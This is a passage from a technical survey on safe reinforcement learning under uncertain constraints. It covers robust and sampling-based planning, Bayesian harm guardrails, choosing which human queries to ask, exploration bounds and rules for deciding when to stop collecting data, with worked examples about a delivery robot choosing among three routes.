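Here n is the number of observed transitions from that state and action, and N_s and N_a are the numbers of states and actions. Because of the term 2 to the power N_s, each state–action pair needs more data as the number of states grows. The number of pairs grows too, so the total data needed grows roughly with the square of the number of states.

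A Bayesian version replaces this radius with the smallest one for which the set contains enough of the posterior probability. This is less cautious, especially with an informative prior, but Petrik and Russell argue that it is still needlessly cautious. A credible region gives a valid lower bound on the return of every policy at once, but the agent needs a valid bound only for the policy it will follow.

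The worst case over a 95% credible set can be much lower than the 95% lower bound for a single quantity. Suppose 100 unknown quantities have independent standard normal posteriors. A ball around the mean needs a radius of 11.2 standard deviations to hold 95% of the probability, so the worst case of any weighted sum over that ball is 11.2 of the sum's standard deviations below its mean. The 95% lower bound for one particular sum is only 1.6 standard deviations below its mean.

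The RSVF algorithm fits the ambiguity set to the value functions used in planning. It starts with a guess at the value function, builds a small set that gives a valid bound for that function, and plans for the worst case in the set. If the bound isn't valid for the resulting plan's value function, RSVF builds a new set that also gives a valid bound for that function, then plans again. This loop may never end, so the agent may have to fall back on credible regions for some states.

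Petrik and Russell tested the sets on a single action with five possible outcomes. A 95% bound should fail about 5% of the time. RSVF's bounds did, while those from the standard set and the credible region never failed. On two complete tasks, RSVF's bounds were again the tightest, but they never failed either, so they were still somewhat looser than necessary.

The same idea applies to unknown constraints. The 89.6% set in the three-route example is fitted to route A, because it leaves out exactly the hypotheses under which route A is closed. But fitting a separate set to every candidate policy brings back the chance constraint and its difficult search.

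### Planning against a sample of models

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces the worst case over a continuous set with a finite sample. In its method, SBSRL, the uncertainty is also about the dynamics, not the constraint. The agent is given the cost function and the budget d, but has to stay within the budget while it learns how the system moves.

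SBSRL draws M possible dynamics models from a Gaussian process before learning starts. As data arrive, it clips each model to the range that the data support. In every episode, the policy has to satisfy

$$J_c(\pi,f^m)\le d-\Delta\qquad\text{for every sampled model } f^1,\dots,f^M .$$

The margin Δ is needed because none of the samples will match the true dynamics exactly. With enough samples, at least one is very likely to be within a distance ζ of the true dynamics, and a suitable Δ covers the remaining difference. Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm tries then stays within the budget. They assume that there is a known limit on how far the true dynamics can be from the initial model, and that at least one policy is safe under all dynamics within that limit.

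The proof needs a very large margin:

$$\Delta=\zeta\,\sqrt{d_x}\;\frac{T^2C_{\max}}{\sigma_w},$$

where d_x is the dimension of the state, T the number of steps, C_max the largest cost per step and σ_w the size of the noise. With four dimensions, 100 steps, costs of at most 1 and noise of 0.1, a sample within 0.001 of the truth would require a margin of 200, which is twice the highest cost an episode can have. A usable margin requires a much closer sample, and so many more samples. Vignola and colleagues say that far fewer are enough in practice.

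In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, SBSRL stayed within the limit throughout training, while a version that enforced the constraint only on the average model exceeded it in both tasks. A neural-network version of SBSRL was also tested on a real remote-controlled car that had to drive around a stack of tyres. It stayed safe and improved on its initial policy, while the version that used the average model had higher collision costs during training.

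A robot with unknown constraints could similarly draw N constraints from its posterior and satisfy all of them. Its caution then depends on N. In the three-route example, if the robot draws 20 independent samples, route A stays open with probability 11% and route B with probability 53%. With 100 samples, B stays open only 4% of the time. A designer who increases N to approximate the posterior more accurately also makes the robot more cautious, perhaps without intending to.

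### Pessimism about events without precedent

The methods so far require the designer to describe the possible bans. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, ask how an agent could avoid disasters that nobody has described. Their idealised agent has a posterior over world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the full history. At every step, the agent collects models, starting with the most probable, until their total posterior probability exceeds β. It then follows the policy whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest.

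Such an agent has little reason to try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, such as a person, who can choose an action on its behalf. The agent defers to the mentor whenever its own worst-case value is zero. Otherwise it defers at random, more often when the mentor seems likely to get much more reward. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero.

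Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. Let μ be the true world-model and w(μ) its prior probability. Then

$$P\big(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}\big)\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)} .$$

The proof uses a "twin" model that makes the same predictions as the true model until E happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. Before E happens, no observation can distinguish the two, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its initial value, c_E. If β is close enough to 1, the twin is in the agent's set, and any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks another action or defers.

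As with the ban on the storeroom, observation gives no evidence against the twin, so the prior has to do all the work.

The theorem can therefore require β to be very close to 1. Suppose the true model has a prior probability of 1% and its twin is a tenth as probable. For a 99% guarantee, β has to be 0.99999. With β = 0.95, the formula gives a number far below zero, which guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which could raise the probability of the true model considerably before the agent takes over.

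The theorem also assumes that the hypotheses include the true model and a twin for every event the designer would want to avoid. The deferral results further assume that the mentor's policy is on the agent's list and that true rewards never fall below some positive amount. Nobody can compute the posterior over a class of models broad enough to make these assumptions plausible. The protection also ends once E has happened and rewards continue, because that refutes the twin. If a mentor enters the storeroom safely even once, the theorem no longer covers the agent entering it.

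### When no acceptable policy is left

A credible set can leave the robot without any useful policy. The robot can then ask a person or take a fallback action, such as stopping where it is, if that is safe. A delivery robot can usually wait, but a car on a motorway can't safely stop in its lane.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) show in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an algorithm either keeps asking a mentor at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The exception is a mentor whose policy comes from a class that an algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. In that case, their algorithm's rate of asking and its shortfall compared with the mentor both approach zero as the task gets longer.

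An ordinary learning algorithm does well if it makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps and the rate keeps falling, but even one catastrophe is unacceptable. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) models the chance of surviving a task as the product of the chances at each step. An agent that avoids catastrophe with probability 99.9% at every step survives 1,000 steps only 37% of the time. The agent's total extra risk over the whole task, not just its average per step, therefore has to approach zero.

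### Guardrails that use cautious theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply the worst-case rule to a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks it if the risk of harm is too high. The guardrail has a posterior over theories of the world, and each theory gives a probability of harm. If the true theory is in the minority, the average over theories can hide a danger that the true theory predicts. The guardrail therefore uses the highest probability of harm in a set of plausible theories:

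$$\mathcal{I}_\alpha=\Big\{\,i:\;P(i\mid D)\ \ge\ \alpha\!\!\sum_{j\text{ ranked no lower than }i}\!\! P(j\mid D)\Big\} .$$

A theory belongs to the set if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Let P(i*) be the prior probability of the true theory. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δP(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate of the probability of harm from any theory in the set is never below the true probability.

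When the true theory generates the data, the probability that its posterior ever drops below δ times its prior is at most δ. If it never drops that low, its posterior stays above α, and because the sum in the definition is at most 1, the true theory is in the set.

In the three-route example, α = 0.05 selects "nothing forbidden" and "only A forbidden", the same two hypotheses as the 95% credible set. But the theorem guarantees much less than 95% coverage for this α. The least probable hypothesis, that both routes are forbidden, had a prior of 0.04. To cover the truth with 95% confidence whichever hypothesis is true, α has to be below 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002. The set then contains all four hypotheses and leaves only route C. A 95% credible set covers the truth with 95% probability on average over the prior, while this guarantee holds for each possible truth and at all times simultaneously, so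 it requires a more cautious policy.

If the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution, it is eventually enough to consider only the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. The theorem doesn't specify how much data this requires.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. The agent had to learn which levers paid well, but a payout above a threshold made the machine explode and ended the episode. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every lever, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked few levers and the agent often died. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the posterior average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. These results only weakly support the worst-case rule, since averaging is much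 easier to compute.

One open problem is over-caution, because almost any harmless action may count as harmful under some theory that fits the data, though a mentor might help. Another is that the guardrail has to search for the most cautious plausible theory every time it checks an action. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a near-term version, in which developers would fine-tune an existing language model to generate hypotheses and use those hypotheses to estimate bounds on worst-case scenarios.

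The later paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) returns to averaging. A neural network learns to approximate the posterior probability of any statement, including statements about harm. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold α compared with saying nothing. Withholding can trigger a safe fallback policy.

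Measuring the increase in risk in log-odds makes this average more cautious than it sounds. Suppose a theory with a probability of 1% predicts that answering will certainly cause harm, and the probability of harm is otherwise one in a million. The average probability of harm rises to about 1%, which raises the log-odds by 9.2, so any moderate threshold would block the answer. If the background risk were already 10%, the same theory would raise the log-odds by only 0.1, and the answer might be allowed.

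Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound multiplies how common such predictors are among untrained networks with similar accuracy by how much training could favour them. Neither quantity can be computed in practice. The argument also requires the exact posterior to be safe enough when used with the guardrail. Checking each answer separately does not establish this, because many small increases in risk can add up. The argument does not cover harm that the posterior fails to predict because the data are too limited.

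## Choosing which data to collect next

The robot in the three-route example avoids A, its best route, because of a 10.5% chance that A is forbidden. A supervisor could quickly tell it whether A is forbidden, but people's time is limited, so the robot has to rank its possible questions without knowing the answers. Choosing data in this way is called active learning.

### Two ways to score a query

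Let q be a query, which may be a question or a request for a demonstration, and let a be the answer. One criterion is the expected information gain, the expected reduction in the entropy of the posterior:

$$\mathrm{IG}(q)=H(C\mid D)-\sum_a P(a\mid q,D)\,H(C\mid D,q,a).$$

If the answer is yes or no and always correct, the information gain equals the entropy of the answer, so it is largest when the robot assigns both answers equal probability.

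The other criterion is the value of information, the expected improvement in the robot's decision:

$$\mathrm{VOI}(q)=\sum_a P(a\mid q,D)\,\max_{\pi}U(\pi\mid D,q,a)-\max_{\pi}U(\pi\mid D).$$

Here U is the score that the robot gives a policy. Under a chance constraint, U is the expected reward, and the maximum covers only policies whose risk is within the tolerance.

With a risk tolerance of 0.05, the robot currently takes B, which earns 8 and has a 0.032 probability of being forbidden. Suppose it asks a well-informed supervisor whether A is forbidden. With probability 0.895 the answer is no, and the robot takes A for a reward of 10. If the answer is yes, the probability that B is forbidden rises to 0.121, which exceeds the tolerance, so the robot has to take C for a reward of 5. The answer provides 0.48 bits of information, and asking raises the expected reward from 8 to about 9.48.

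Asking about B resolves 0.20 bits of uncertainty. If B is allowed, the risk on A is still 9.5%, so the robot stays on B. If B is forbidden, it takes C. Asking lowers the expected reward to about 7.9, so by this measure the robot is better off not asking.

That conclusion is wrong, because the question also removes a 3.2% risk of breaking the rule. The chance constraint does not count this benefit, since it treats every risk below the tolerance as acceptable. The value of a question should therefore include safety as well as reward. One way to do this is to score policies by expected reward minus a penalty for each violation. The value of a question can then never be negative, because the robot could always ignore the answer. Under a chance constraint, the robot is not allowed to ignore an answer that raises a route's risk above the tolerance.

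The table also includes the queries of watching the same expert make another trip and asking whether a trip on C is better than a trip on A. The comparison query uses the earlier model without a margin.

| Query | Information gain, bits | Expected reward, chance rule | Risk of a violation, chance rule | Value with a penalty of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.00 | 3.2% | 0 |
| Is A forbidden? | 0.48 | 9.48 | 0% | 2.74 |
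| Is B forbidden? | 0.20 | 7.91 | 0% | 1.17 |
| Watch another trip | 0.11 | 9.05 | 1.5% | 1.71 |
| Is C better than A? | 0.12 | 9.34 | 3.9% | 1.05 |

Asking about A is best by every measure, but the ranking of the other options depends on the measure. Asking about B gives more information than another trip, but the trip is worth more because its information is mostly about whether the robot can use A. The comparison looks excellent on reward alone, but an answer in favour of A lowers the risk on A to just under 5%, so the robot switches to A and its overall risk goes up.

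### Where the two criteria go wrong

Information gain is easy to compute from BICRL's posterior. If a state's label is sure to be correct, the robot needs only that state's entry in the posterior mean. The value of information takes more computation, because the robot has to plan again for each possible label.

Expected information gain is the easier criterion to compute, but it can waste questions. If the prior gives a 50% probability that the storeroom is off limits, asking about it yields one bit, the most that any yes-or-no question can. But if no sensible route passes through the storeroom, the answer won't change the agent's route.

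*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* addresses the same problem for unknown rewards. Once a learner knows that one action is worse than another, it can choose between them, but a learner that minimises entropy may keep asking how much worse. The paper's PAC-EIG criterion instead measures information about the current policy's mistakes:

$$\alpha(s_0)=I(\tau;E\mid s_0,D),$$

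where τ is the demonstration that the expert would give from the starting state s₀. For every state and action, E records whether choosing that action instead would gain nothing, less than ε(1 − γ), or at least that much. The threshold is ε(1 − γ) because losses below it at every step add up, with discounting, to less than ε.

A similar criterion for constraints would measure information about which permitted route is best. In the three-route example, asking about B provides 0.07 bits of this information, and another trip provides 0.11 bits. The value of information gives the same ranking at a penalty of 40, but it requires the designer to choose a penalty, which this criterion does not.

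Simpler rules can fail badly. Under one earlier rule, the learner requests demonstrations from states where the expert's actions are hard to predict. In a grid world with a "jail" that the agent cannot leave, all actions in the jail are equally good, so a noisy expert picks among them at random. The learner can therefore keep requesting demonstrations from the jail forever without learning anything. Information gain avoids this problem because it subtracts the randomness that would remain if the learner knew the reward.

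The value of information can also mislead a robot that looks only one question ahead. Suppose a corridor crosses two cells, each forbidden independently with probability 10%, and the robot tolerates at most a 5% risk of entering a forbidden cell. Learning that one cell is allowed still leaves a 10% risk, so asking about either cell alone cannot open the corridor and has zero value. Asking about both would open it with probability 81%. Each question has an information gain of 0.47 bits, so a robot that chose questions by information gain would at least start asking.

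Neither criterion protects the robot from a wrong model. In the earlier example of the closed doorway, ten trips made the robot almost certain that the ward was off limits, although it was open. A question about the ward would have an information gain of less than 0.0001 bits, so the robot would never ask it, even though the answer would expose the error. It makes sense to use some questions to check things the robot is already almost certain of, especially where a mistake would be dangerous.

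### What each kind of query can reveal

A label for a state or route is the most direct evidence, but people sometimes give wrong labels. If the supervisor is wrong one time in ten, asking about A reduces uncertainty by 0.22 bits instead of 0.48, and the expected reward under the chance rule is 9.08 instead of 9.48. Isolated labels can also be awkward to give. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning* suggests that people may find it more natural to drive in a simulator for a while than to label many unrelated snapshots.

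In a critique, a person marks the unacceptable parts of a trajectory. The robot learns where the problem is, which it can't learn from a verdict on the whole trajectory. If a path crosses five cells, each forbidden independently with probability 10%, a yes-or-no verdict on the path provides 0.98 bits, while a complete critique provides 2.34 bits. The robot can show the path on a screen, so nobody has to enter a forbidden cell.

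Comparisons are usually weak evidence about whether something is forbidden, because a person may prefer one trip to another for reasons unrelated to any constraint. They are more useful for learning how bad different violations are, as in PBICRL.

A demonstration's usefulness depends heavily on where it starts and ends. The hospital's laboratory and ward are almost equally likely to be off limits, and watching the porter's usual errand again would barely help distinguish between these possibilities, providing only 0.18 bits of information. Suppose the robot instead asks the porter to make the robot's own delivery, and the porter values the four routes as the robot does. If one of the two places is off limits, the porter will probably go through the other, so watching this one trip would provide 0.80 bits.

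Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, in *INQUIRE*, use a single formula to compare different kinds of query. They interpret every answer c as accepting one set of trajectories, c⁺, and rejecting another, c⁻. A demonstration accepts one trajectory and rejects all the others from the same start. A comparison rejects only the alternative, and a correction rejects the robot's original attempt. If ω is a candidate set of reward weights and φ(t) contains the features of trajectory t, the probability of the answer is

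$$P(c\mid\omega)=\frac{\sum_{t\in c^+}e^{\beta\,\phi(t)\cdot\omega}}{\sum_{t\in c^+\cup c^-}e^{\beta\,\phi(t)\cdot\omega}} .$$

The robot can then calculate the information gain of every available query and choose the best. In three of the four simulated domains, INQUIRE first requested a demonstration and then mostly comparisons. In the fourth, where demonstrations were not available, it requested corrections for the first 14 to 18 queries and then comparisons. On average, it learned better than robots that used only one kind of query. The advantage was clearest when the robot had to make every query from the same starting state, because a second demonstration from there would add almost nothing to the first.

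INQUIRE can also account for people's effort. Fitzgerald and colleagues rated the effort of a demonstration at 20, a correction at 15, a comparison at 10 and a yes-or-no judgment at 5, which made the robot choose yes-or-no judgments more often. But they divide the information gain by the logarithm of the rating, so a demonstration has to be only 1.9 times as informative as a yes-or-no judgment for the robot to choose it, even though its rating is four times as high. Dividing by the rating itself would be better for getting the most information from a fixed amount of a person's time. The experiments used simulated teachers and unknown rewards, so they are only indirect evidence about constraints.

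### Demonstrations that press against the boundary

Choosing good starts and goals is harder in a continuous space. Qiu and colleagues do this with GP-ACL, which builds on the Gaussian-process constraint model described earlier. Each query specifies a start and a goal, and the demonstrator responds with a smooth, locally optimal path between them that satisfies the constraint.

Such a path gives precise evidence only where it touches the boundary of the forbidden region. The ideal query would therefore produce a path that touches the boundary where the model is most uncertain. The robot cannot solve this problem directly, because the demonstrator's path depends on the constraint that the robot is trying to learn. GP-ACL uses samples from the posterior in place of the true constraint:

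1. It fits the Gaussian process to the contact points found so far and draws several complete constraint functions.
2. On the boundary of each sampled constraint, it finds the point where the posterior variance is largest.
3. It chooses starts and goals that should force the demonstrator to press against the boundary near that point.
4. It collects the demonstrations, adds their contact points to the data and repeats.

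The third step depends on the shape of the obstacle. Suppose the sampled obstacle is a round pillar of radius 1 metre centred at (0, 0), and the most uncertain point on its boundary is (0, 1). GP-ACL moves a short distance into the pillar, say to (0, 0.9), and draws a line through that point at right angles to the constraint's gradient. It then searches along the line for the nearest acceptable points on either side of the pillar, perhaps (−0.5, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.9). The straight path between them would cut through the pillar. If the real obstacle has this shape, the shortest permitted path follows its boundary for about half a metre, centred on the uncertain point.

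In three dimensions there are many such lines, and GP-ACL picks the one along which the sampled obstacle extends farthest. If the boundary curves inwards, like the wall of an alcove, a path between points chosen this way might not touch it. GP-ACL therefore generates a second pair of points along the gradient. The true shape is unknown, so GP-ACL requests demonstrations for both pairs.

Each start and goal must be permitted under the sampled constraint, with a small margin, and have at least a minimum posterior probability of being permitted. Qiu and colleagues set this minimum at 0.55 for most points but at 0.3 for one end of the second pair. GP-ACL may therefore choose a start that is probably forbidden. A porter asked to start there could refuse, and the refusal would be useful evidence, but the algorithm has no step for using it.

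The samples also probably understate the uncertainty. Qiu and colleagues multiply each sample's random deviation from the posterior mean by 0.1 to 0.3, whereas an ordinary posterior sample would use a factor of 1. This matters less for choosing queries than it would for planning, but it keeps the sampled boundaries close to the current best guess.

They compared GP-ACL with choosing starts and goals at random. The table shows the share of test points that each method wrongly classified as permitted or forbidden:

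| Simulated system and constraint | GP-ACL | Random queries |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first obstacle | 0.04% | 2.1% |
| Unicycle, second obstacle | 0.00% | 0.9% |
| Unicycle, third obstacle | 0.4% | 5.1% |
| Quadcopter, hourglass-shaped obstacle | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| Point mass in three dimensions | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| Point mass in two dimensions, rectangular obstacle | 2.4% | 3.1% |

Most of the improvement for the unicycle came near the edges of the obstacles, where the random queries had left the boundary poorly defined. The advantage was smallest for the rectangle, possibly because a smooth Gaussian process fits sharp corners badly. Qiu and colleagues also report better results for a seven-joint robot arm, in simulation and on hardware. They give no accuracy figure for the arm because a seven-dimensional space is hard to sample well enough to measure accuracy.

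These results are strong for a method that needs no examples of violations. However, the simulated demonstrations came from an optimiser that satisfied the method's assumption of local optimality. A less precise porter creates false contact points, and choosing the queries carefully would not prevent them.

### Asking only about options that could still be best

GP-ACL collects data wherever the boundary is uncertain, including places that no useful route will go near. In *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lindner (2023) argues that a reinforcement-learning agent needs data that help it find a good policy and doesn't need a model that is equally accurate everywhere.

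*Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner et al., 2022) applies this idea to constraints. In its linear bandit problem, the learner chooses from a fixed list of options, each with a list of features x. The reward θᵀx is known, but the constraint value φᵀx is not. An option is permitted if its constraint value is at most zero. Each query returns a noisy measurement of one option's constraint value. In one example, a manufacturer wants the cookie with the fewest calories that at least 95% of customers like. The manufacturer can easily calculate calories from the recipe, but must bake and test a cookie to find out whether customers like it.

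Their algorithm, Adaptive Constraint Learning (ACOL), computes a confidence interval from l(x) to u(x) for each option's constraint value. Let r̄ be the highest reward among options that are already known, with high confidence, to be permitted. The options still worth investigating are

$$\mathcal{U}=\{x:\ l(x)\le 0<u(x)\ \text{ and }\ \theta^{\top}x>\bar r\}.$$

ACOL drops an option from the set once it is clearly permitted, forbidden or no better than a permitted alternative. In each round, it chooses measurements that shrink the widest interval among the remaining options. It may still measure a dropped option, because that gives information about remaining options with similar features.

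In the three-route example, only C is known to be permitted at first, so A and B are both worth investigating. If A turns out to be permitted, r̄ rises to 10 and B drops out of the set, so the robot never needs to learn whether B is forbidden. If A turns out to be forbidden, B stays in the set.

Lindner and colleagues prove a lower bound on how many queries any algorithm needs. To find the best permitted option with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected number is at least

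$$2\log\!\Big(\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}\Big)\;\max_{x:\ \theta^{\top}x\,\ge\,\theta^{\top}x^*}\frac{\|x\|^2_{A^{-1}}}{(\phi^{\top}x)^2},$$

where x* is the best permitted option. The numerator measures how uncertain the option's constraint value remains under the chosen mix of measurements, which determines the matrix A. The denominator is the squared distance from the limit. Options that earn less than x* don't appear in the bound at all.

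For a single option, noise with a standard deviation of 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 17 measurements if the constraint value is 0.5 away from the limit and 424 if it is 0.1 away. Options close to the limit therefore need by far the most measurements. ACOL finds the best permitted option with probability at least 1 − δ, and its number of queries matches the lower bound in the worst case. In synthetic tests it performed about as well as an oracle that used the true constraint values to choose its queries. It also needed considerably fewer queries than the alternatives in a driving simulation.

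These guarantees rely on the constraint being linear in the features. ACOL uses confidence intervals instead of a posterior, so it cannot use a prior. But its rule for dropping options would also work with posterior probabilities, and it would avoid most of the replanning needed to compute the value of information.

### Exploring an unknown environment

So far the robot could ask about any state, but often it must first learn what its actions do and how to reach the state. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) studies an agent that knows neither the dynamics nor the expert's policy. In each state it visits, the agent observes the result of its action and the action the expert would choose.

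They prove that the error in the estimated cost of an action a in state s is, with high probability, at most

$$\mathcal{C}_k(s,a)=\min\Big\{\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ell_k(s,a)}{2N_k(s,a)}},\;C_{\max}\Big\},$$

where N_k is the number of times the agent has tried the action there by round k, ℓ_k grows only logarithmically with that number, σ depends on the task, and C_max is the highest possible cost. Four times as many visits thus roughly halve the bound.

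Their first algorithm, BEAR, uses this error bound as the reward for exploration, so the agent goes where its estimates could be worst. Their second, PCSE, explores only with policies that might be optimal, which must have a high estimated reward and an estimated cost not too far above the budget. Like ACOL, PCSE avoids collecting data on behaviour that the agent would never choose.

The algorithms do not try to identify one true constraint. They estimate the set of minimal cost functions that would explain the expert's behaviour. With probability at least 1 − δ, every cost function in the true set has a close match in the estimated set, and vice versa. For S states, A actions and an accuracy of ε, the number of samples that BEAR needs is at most of the order of

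$$\frac{\sigma^2 S A}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. PCSE's bound is never larger, and it is smaller when forbidden actions are much more costly than permitted ones.

The bound shows how the data requirement grows, but it isn't useful for planning a real experiment. For example, a 9-by-9 grid might have eight moves, γ = 0.9, rewards and costs of at most 1, and a smallest nonzero reward difference of 0.1 between actions. The formula then gives σ ≈ 3,500, and an accuracy of 0.1 requires up to 8 × 10¹³ samples.

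In practice the algorithms need far less data. Yue and colleagues tested them on four small grid worlds with a 5% chance of a random move and compared them with four standard exploration strategies, including random exploration. PCSE needed the fewest samples and reached final performance similar to the others. In two of the grids, the learned constraints never fully matched the true ones, because some of the forbidden cells had no effect on the expert's best route. More exploration of this kind would not reveal those cells, but asking about them directly could.

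### The danger of learning by violating

An agent can get more reward than the expert only by breaking the constraint, so one that explores high-reward behaviour is likely to find constraints by violating them. PCSE is designed to concentrate on high-reward behaviour.

PCSE limits the estimated cost of exploration, but the limit is very loose at first. The estimated cost can exceed the best achievable cost by up to four times the current error plus the budget. With γ = 0.9 and costs of at most 1 per step, the initial error is 10, so the allowance is at least 40, although the highest possible total cost is 10. The limit therefore rules out nothing until the agent has collected a good deal of data.

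ACOL also allows violations while it learns and requires only the final choice to satisfy the constraints. Lindner and colleagues justify this by assuming that the manufacturer tests unsafe driving controllers in a simulator, but the same approach would be dangerous on a public road.

Trying A to see whether the porters object provides the same 0.48 bits as asking the supervisor, but with a 10.5% chance of breaking the rule. Even when a violation does little harm, the robot should count its expected penalty against the query. With a penalty of 40, trying A has an expected penalty of about 4.2 points, while asking takes the supervisor's time for one question.

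A chance constraint on exploration prevents the most dangerous experiments, but it can also stop the robot from learning what it needs. At a tolerance of 0.05, the robot may try B but not A. If nobody objects to B, the probability of a ban on A falls only from 0.105 to 0.095, which is still above the tolerance, so the robot can never discover by itself that A is allowed.

The tolerance also has to cover the whole period of exploration, because the risks of trips to different places add up.

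Questions, critiques and requested demonstrations avoid most of this risk because they draw on people who already know the rule. A simulator makes physical mistakes harmless, but it cannot reveal a rule that nobody has programmed into it, so someone who knows the rule still has to review the robot's simulated behavior and say which parts were unacceptable.

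## Deciding when to stop collecting data

Every question, critique or demonstration takes the time of someone who knows the rule, so the robot also has to decide when it has enough data. Four common stopping rules are:

1. **The posterior entropy is below a threshold h:** $H(C\mid D)\le h$.
2. **The best remaining question is worth less than it costs:** $\max_q\,[\mathrm{VOI}(q)-k(q)]\le 0$, where k(q) is the cost of query q.
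3. **The policy is good enough at the required confidence:** $P(\mathrm{regret}(\pi,C)\le\varepsilon\mid D)\ge 1-\delta$, where regret is the reward lost compared with the best permitted policy, and a forbidden policy never counts as good enough.
4. **No remaining hypothesis would change the policy:** $\bigcap_{C\in\mathcal S}\Pi^*_C\neq\varnothing$, where Π*_C contains the best policies under hypothesis C. Some policy is then the best choice under every hypothesis in the credible set 𝒮.

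In the three-route example, suppose the entropy threshold is 0.1 bits and the robot loses 0.5 points for each question it asks and 40 for each violation. The third rule requires 95% confidence that the route is allowed and within 1 point of the best one, and the fourth uses a 99% credible set. The robot has seen one trip on A and one on B. It then learns that A is allowed, but building work later closes A.

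| Stopping rule | After the two trips | Once A is known to be allowed | After A closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low entropy | 0.67 bits: go on | 0.15 bits: go on | 0.15 bits: go on |
| No question worth its cost | best is worth 2.74: go on | worth 0: stop | worth 0.78: go on |
| Good enough policy | go on | stop with A | stop with B |
| No change of policy | go on | stop with A | go on |

Once the robot knows that A is allowed, it will take A whether or not B is forbidden. The three rules based on decisions therefore stop, but the entropy rule keeps the robot collecting data about B. Watching more trips may not lower the entropy at first. The next trip will probably be on A, which would raise the entropy from 0.15 to 0.18 bits, because an expert barred from B would use A more often.

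When A closes, the robot has to choose between B and C, so whether B is forbidden matters again. The probability that B is forbidden is still 0.021, but the decision has changed. The robot should therefore store the posterior and apply the stopping rule again for each new task.

What the robot has learned about the constraint remains useful when its goal changes. In a driving simulation, Lindner and colleagues changed the goal from keeping a certain speed to pulling over. A controller with the preferences built in as a constraint managed the new task without any tuning, while one with the same preferences built in as a penalty failed because the penalty was too strong.

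### Where each rule fails

Entropy is a sensible measure if the goal is to learn the constraint itself, for example if the hospital wants a complete map of its restricted areas. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* similarly distinguishes learning a reward from learning a policy, since a scientist studying what motivates mice in a maze wants only the reward. For a robot with a job to do, an entropy threshold can stop data collection too early. If the only remaining uncertainty is a 1.3% probability that one ban exists, the entropy is 0.1 bits, but 1.3% may be far too high if a violation could injure someone.

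The cost-based rule stops too early when only a combination of answers is useful. In the earlier corridor with two doubtful cells, neither question has any value by itself. But suppose using the corridor would earn 3 extra points and each question deducts 1. Asking about the second cell only if the first is allowed then gains 2.43 points on average and deducts 1.9. The rule therefore has to evaluate sequences of questions. It also has to count every trip that will benefit from an answer, since asking about A is worth 2.74 points for one trip but 274 for a hundred.

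Researchers have also used information gain in place of the value of information. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) stops when the information from a question no longer justifies its cost. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) tested such a rule with simulated users in four environments, and the total information gained minus the cost of the questions was close to the best possible. The designer of such a rule has to decide how much effort one bit of information is worth.

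A "good enough" rule can stop data collection even when the robot could easily do better. If the designer accepts a loss of 2 points, the robot can stop after the first two trips and use B, which is permitted with probability 0.968 and earns at most 2 points less than the best permitted route. But asking one question about A would raise the robot's expected reward by about 1.5 points on every later trip.

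The "no change of policy" rule has the opposite fault and can make the robot collect a lot of data for a trivial improvement. If A earned 8.01 instead of 10, the robot would still have to find out whether A is allowed, for a gain of 0.01 points. The rule also needs a credible set, because a model with a finite penalty never rules out any hypothesis completely, and a robot that had to consider all of them might never stop collecting data.

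### Testing whether the reward is high enough

Subramanian and colleagues built a version of the "good enough" rule into confidence-aware ICRL, the method that uses a quantile to make its constraint as strict as a chosen confidence level requires. The user specifies that level and a minimum reward. The test then works as follows:

1. Infer a constraint from the available demonstrations at the chosen confidence.
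2. Train a policy that obeys the constraint.
3. If the policy's reward reaches the minimum, stop. Otherwise, collect more demonstrations and repeat.

The test works because scarce data lead to a strict constraint, which leaves the policy little room to earn reward.

When the method was run at 80% confidence on five simulated robots, reward rose as the number of expert trajectories increased from 100 to 200 to 300, and the violation rate eventually fell below 20% for every robot except the pendulum. In another experiment, the smallest number of trajectories that met the walking robot's required reward grew as that requirement was raised from 1,000 to 2,000 in steps of 200.

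These results show that the test responds to data as intended, but failing it does not prove that there is too little data. Training may have found a poor policy, or the required reward may be impossible to reach. If A really is forbidden in the three-route example, no permitted route earns more than 8, so a robot that requires 9 will ask for demonstrations forever. A user can lower the required confidence instead of collecting more data, but this raises the risk that the constraint is too lax.

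### Judging demonstrations by regret

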